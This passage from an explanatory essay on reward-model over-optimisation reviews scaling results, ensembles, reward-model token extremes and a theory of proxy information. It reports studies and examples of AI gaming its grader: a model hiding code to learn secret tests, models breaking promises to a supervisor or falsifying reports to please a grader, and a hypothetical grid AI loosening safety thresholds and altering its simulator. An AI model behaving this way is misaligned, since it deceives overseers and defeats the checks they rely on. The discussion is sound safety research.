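| 600 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 billion | 6.5 |

Doubling the limit for 300,000 comparisons would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons, which is discouraging if the aim is to make a proxy safe under unlimited optimisation just by collecting more data. But a gain of 5.2 standard deviations would already mean an answer better than all but one in about eight million, so a modest amount of data could in principle support much useful optimisation.

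The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the quality of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. The predicted shape fitted the measured peaks closely even though real reward models generalise from one answer to another, which might be expected to let them do better than the formula predicts. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the gold model's labels contained no noise. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a logarithm also implies steeply diminishing returns.

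The formula also suggests limiting optimisation to a budget K that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget misses possible improvements, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers widely agree on having some limit of this kind.

Another approach is to score answers with an ensemble of several reward models. Research that Aouad and colleagues cite found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, but if they have all learned to overrate longer answers, their average will overrate them too.

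Collecting new judgements during training may help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. Ten rounds would add 2.3βd and a hundred 4.6βd. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Their result gives some support to Grace's point that small errors do less harm if people can keep correcting them.

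### When a model reasons about its grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold for systems able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, which the models of 2022 could not do. Newer models can at least reason about what is scoring them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the task's secret tests contained.

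In their own experiment, the researchers tested whether training makes a model care more about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, than about what its developers want. Ordinary good behaviour satisfies both, so they trained models to believe that the two conflict. One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested.

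The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of promises each version broke.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
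|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The gap also widened on a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify a report. Tests of trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, gave similar results. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, but their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

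Training a model specifically to exploit its tests had a similar effect. On one style choice, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. Kimi K2.5's shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results are direct evidence for the adoption claim, because optimisation seems to have changed what the model was trying to do. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an observer who saw only that would have concluded that it valued honesty highly. A survey could mislead in the same way if the model answered as though a grader would score it.

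The results do not show that released models behave like this, since developers normally add safety training. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than it had before reading the invented documents, so the documents seem to have made honesty more salient in general. The gap between the copies is therefore more meaningful than either copy's rate alone.

### What do models rate highest?

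In a survey, a model chooses among a few answers that a person has written. Searching all possible answers for the one a model rates highest is closer to the situation in the fragility argument.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or piece of text that a model handles as a unit. The models' vocabularies contained about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, including emoji and fragments of computer code.

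The highest-scoring items in this search were recognisably human. They included "love", "wonder" and "hope" for one model, while "freedom" ranked first for another. The oddest was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own. It is obscure but doesn't suggest inhuman values. None of these items resembled the face detector's meaningless pattern, which is good evidence for Grace's view.

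The lowest-scoring items are more worrying. Words for Black people and gay people came near the bottom, in one model alongside "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training. A system that only looked for the best answer would never encounter this error, but one that tried to eliminate whatever scored badly could do terrible harm. The models also disagreed considerably, so at least some must be poor guides to what people prefer.

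A vocabulary is also a small and unusually sensible set of options, since most of its words already mean something to people. But there are about 10^54 possible ten-token answers, too many to check them all.

The Center for AI Safety has searched larger spaces by optimising text, images and "soft prompts" to be as attractive as possible to a language model. Soft prompts are sequences of numbers fed straight into the model, which need not correspond to any words. The only training signal was the model's choice between pairs of options. According to Fortune (2026), some of the winning texts describe an idealised life, with sunlight through leaves and children laughing. An optimised image made a model report greater wellbeing and made it less likely to end the conversation.

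The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes these as "additional alien preferences", because the models preferred scenes that seem mundane. Most people would enjoy the scenes, so the alien part may be how highly the models rank them. The best way to find out would be to have people choose between the same options. The images and soft prompts are closer to the image a face detector scores highest, because the search could pick patterns that mean nothing to people. Text is more constrained, and that alone could explain why the winning texts sound human.

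A high rating also doesn't mean that a model would try to bring something about. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) points out that most of the evidence in the wellbeing research is behavioural, so it concerns what models choose and say. Choosing a description of sunlight is very different from working to fill the universe with sunlight. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did not write better even when promised a highly ranked outcome.

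### How much further would a powerful system search?

We can measure the strength of a search in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers takes 13 bits, the best of 60,000 takes about 16, and the best of 256,000 tokens takes about 18. A system that could redesign an economy or invent new technologies would have far more options.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to work out mathematically what happens in such a search. They consider a system that judges outcomes by a proxy and knows its environment well enough to get the outcome it rates highest. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share that is safe, t the required chance of a safe result, and a the chance that any particular outcome is achievable in the situation the system ends up in. The proxy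 must then contain at least this many bits of information about what people value:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/s) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − s))]

The part in brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe and the required chance is 90%, this is about 17.5 bits. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to identify a safe one for every situation that might arise. If a is one in a billion, the total is 17.5 billion bits, well above the range Yudkowsky suggested.

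As in the work of Aouad and colleagues, the proof assumes that outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to poison one town would reveal nothing about poisoning the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Grace would object that systems that learn from data are useful because they generalise. If a model had learned that outcomes in which people die against their will are bad, that fact alone would rule out a huge number of unsafe outcomes in every situation. The theorem therefore shows how fragile value would be if outcomes had little in common, but not whether they do. The over-optimisation curves suggest that generalisation helps a great deal up to a point and then fails, but nobody knows where that point would be for a much more capable model.

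Turning written principles into another score for outcomes does not avoid the problem, and Marklund and colleagues include rewards derived from a constitution in their analysis. In one of their examples, an AI maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The theorems cover only objectives that score outcomes, so they do not apply to a principle that directly forbids an action, such as tampering with the simulator.

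The same paper also gives grounds for optimism. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy that improves on the starting point when optimised by some limited amount. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement would be, but the experiments with reward models show that it can be substantial.

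Marklund and colleagues suggest either limiting what a system can do or having it keep learning people's preferences as it works. The second approach would allow stronger optimisation, but it depends on people recognising a bad result while they can still reverse it. They can usually do this with a chatbot's answers, but with the grid, the simulator would give them no warning before the blackout.
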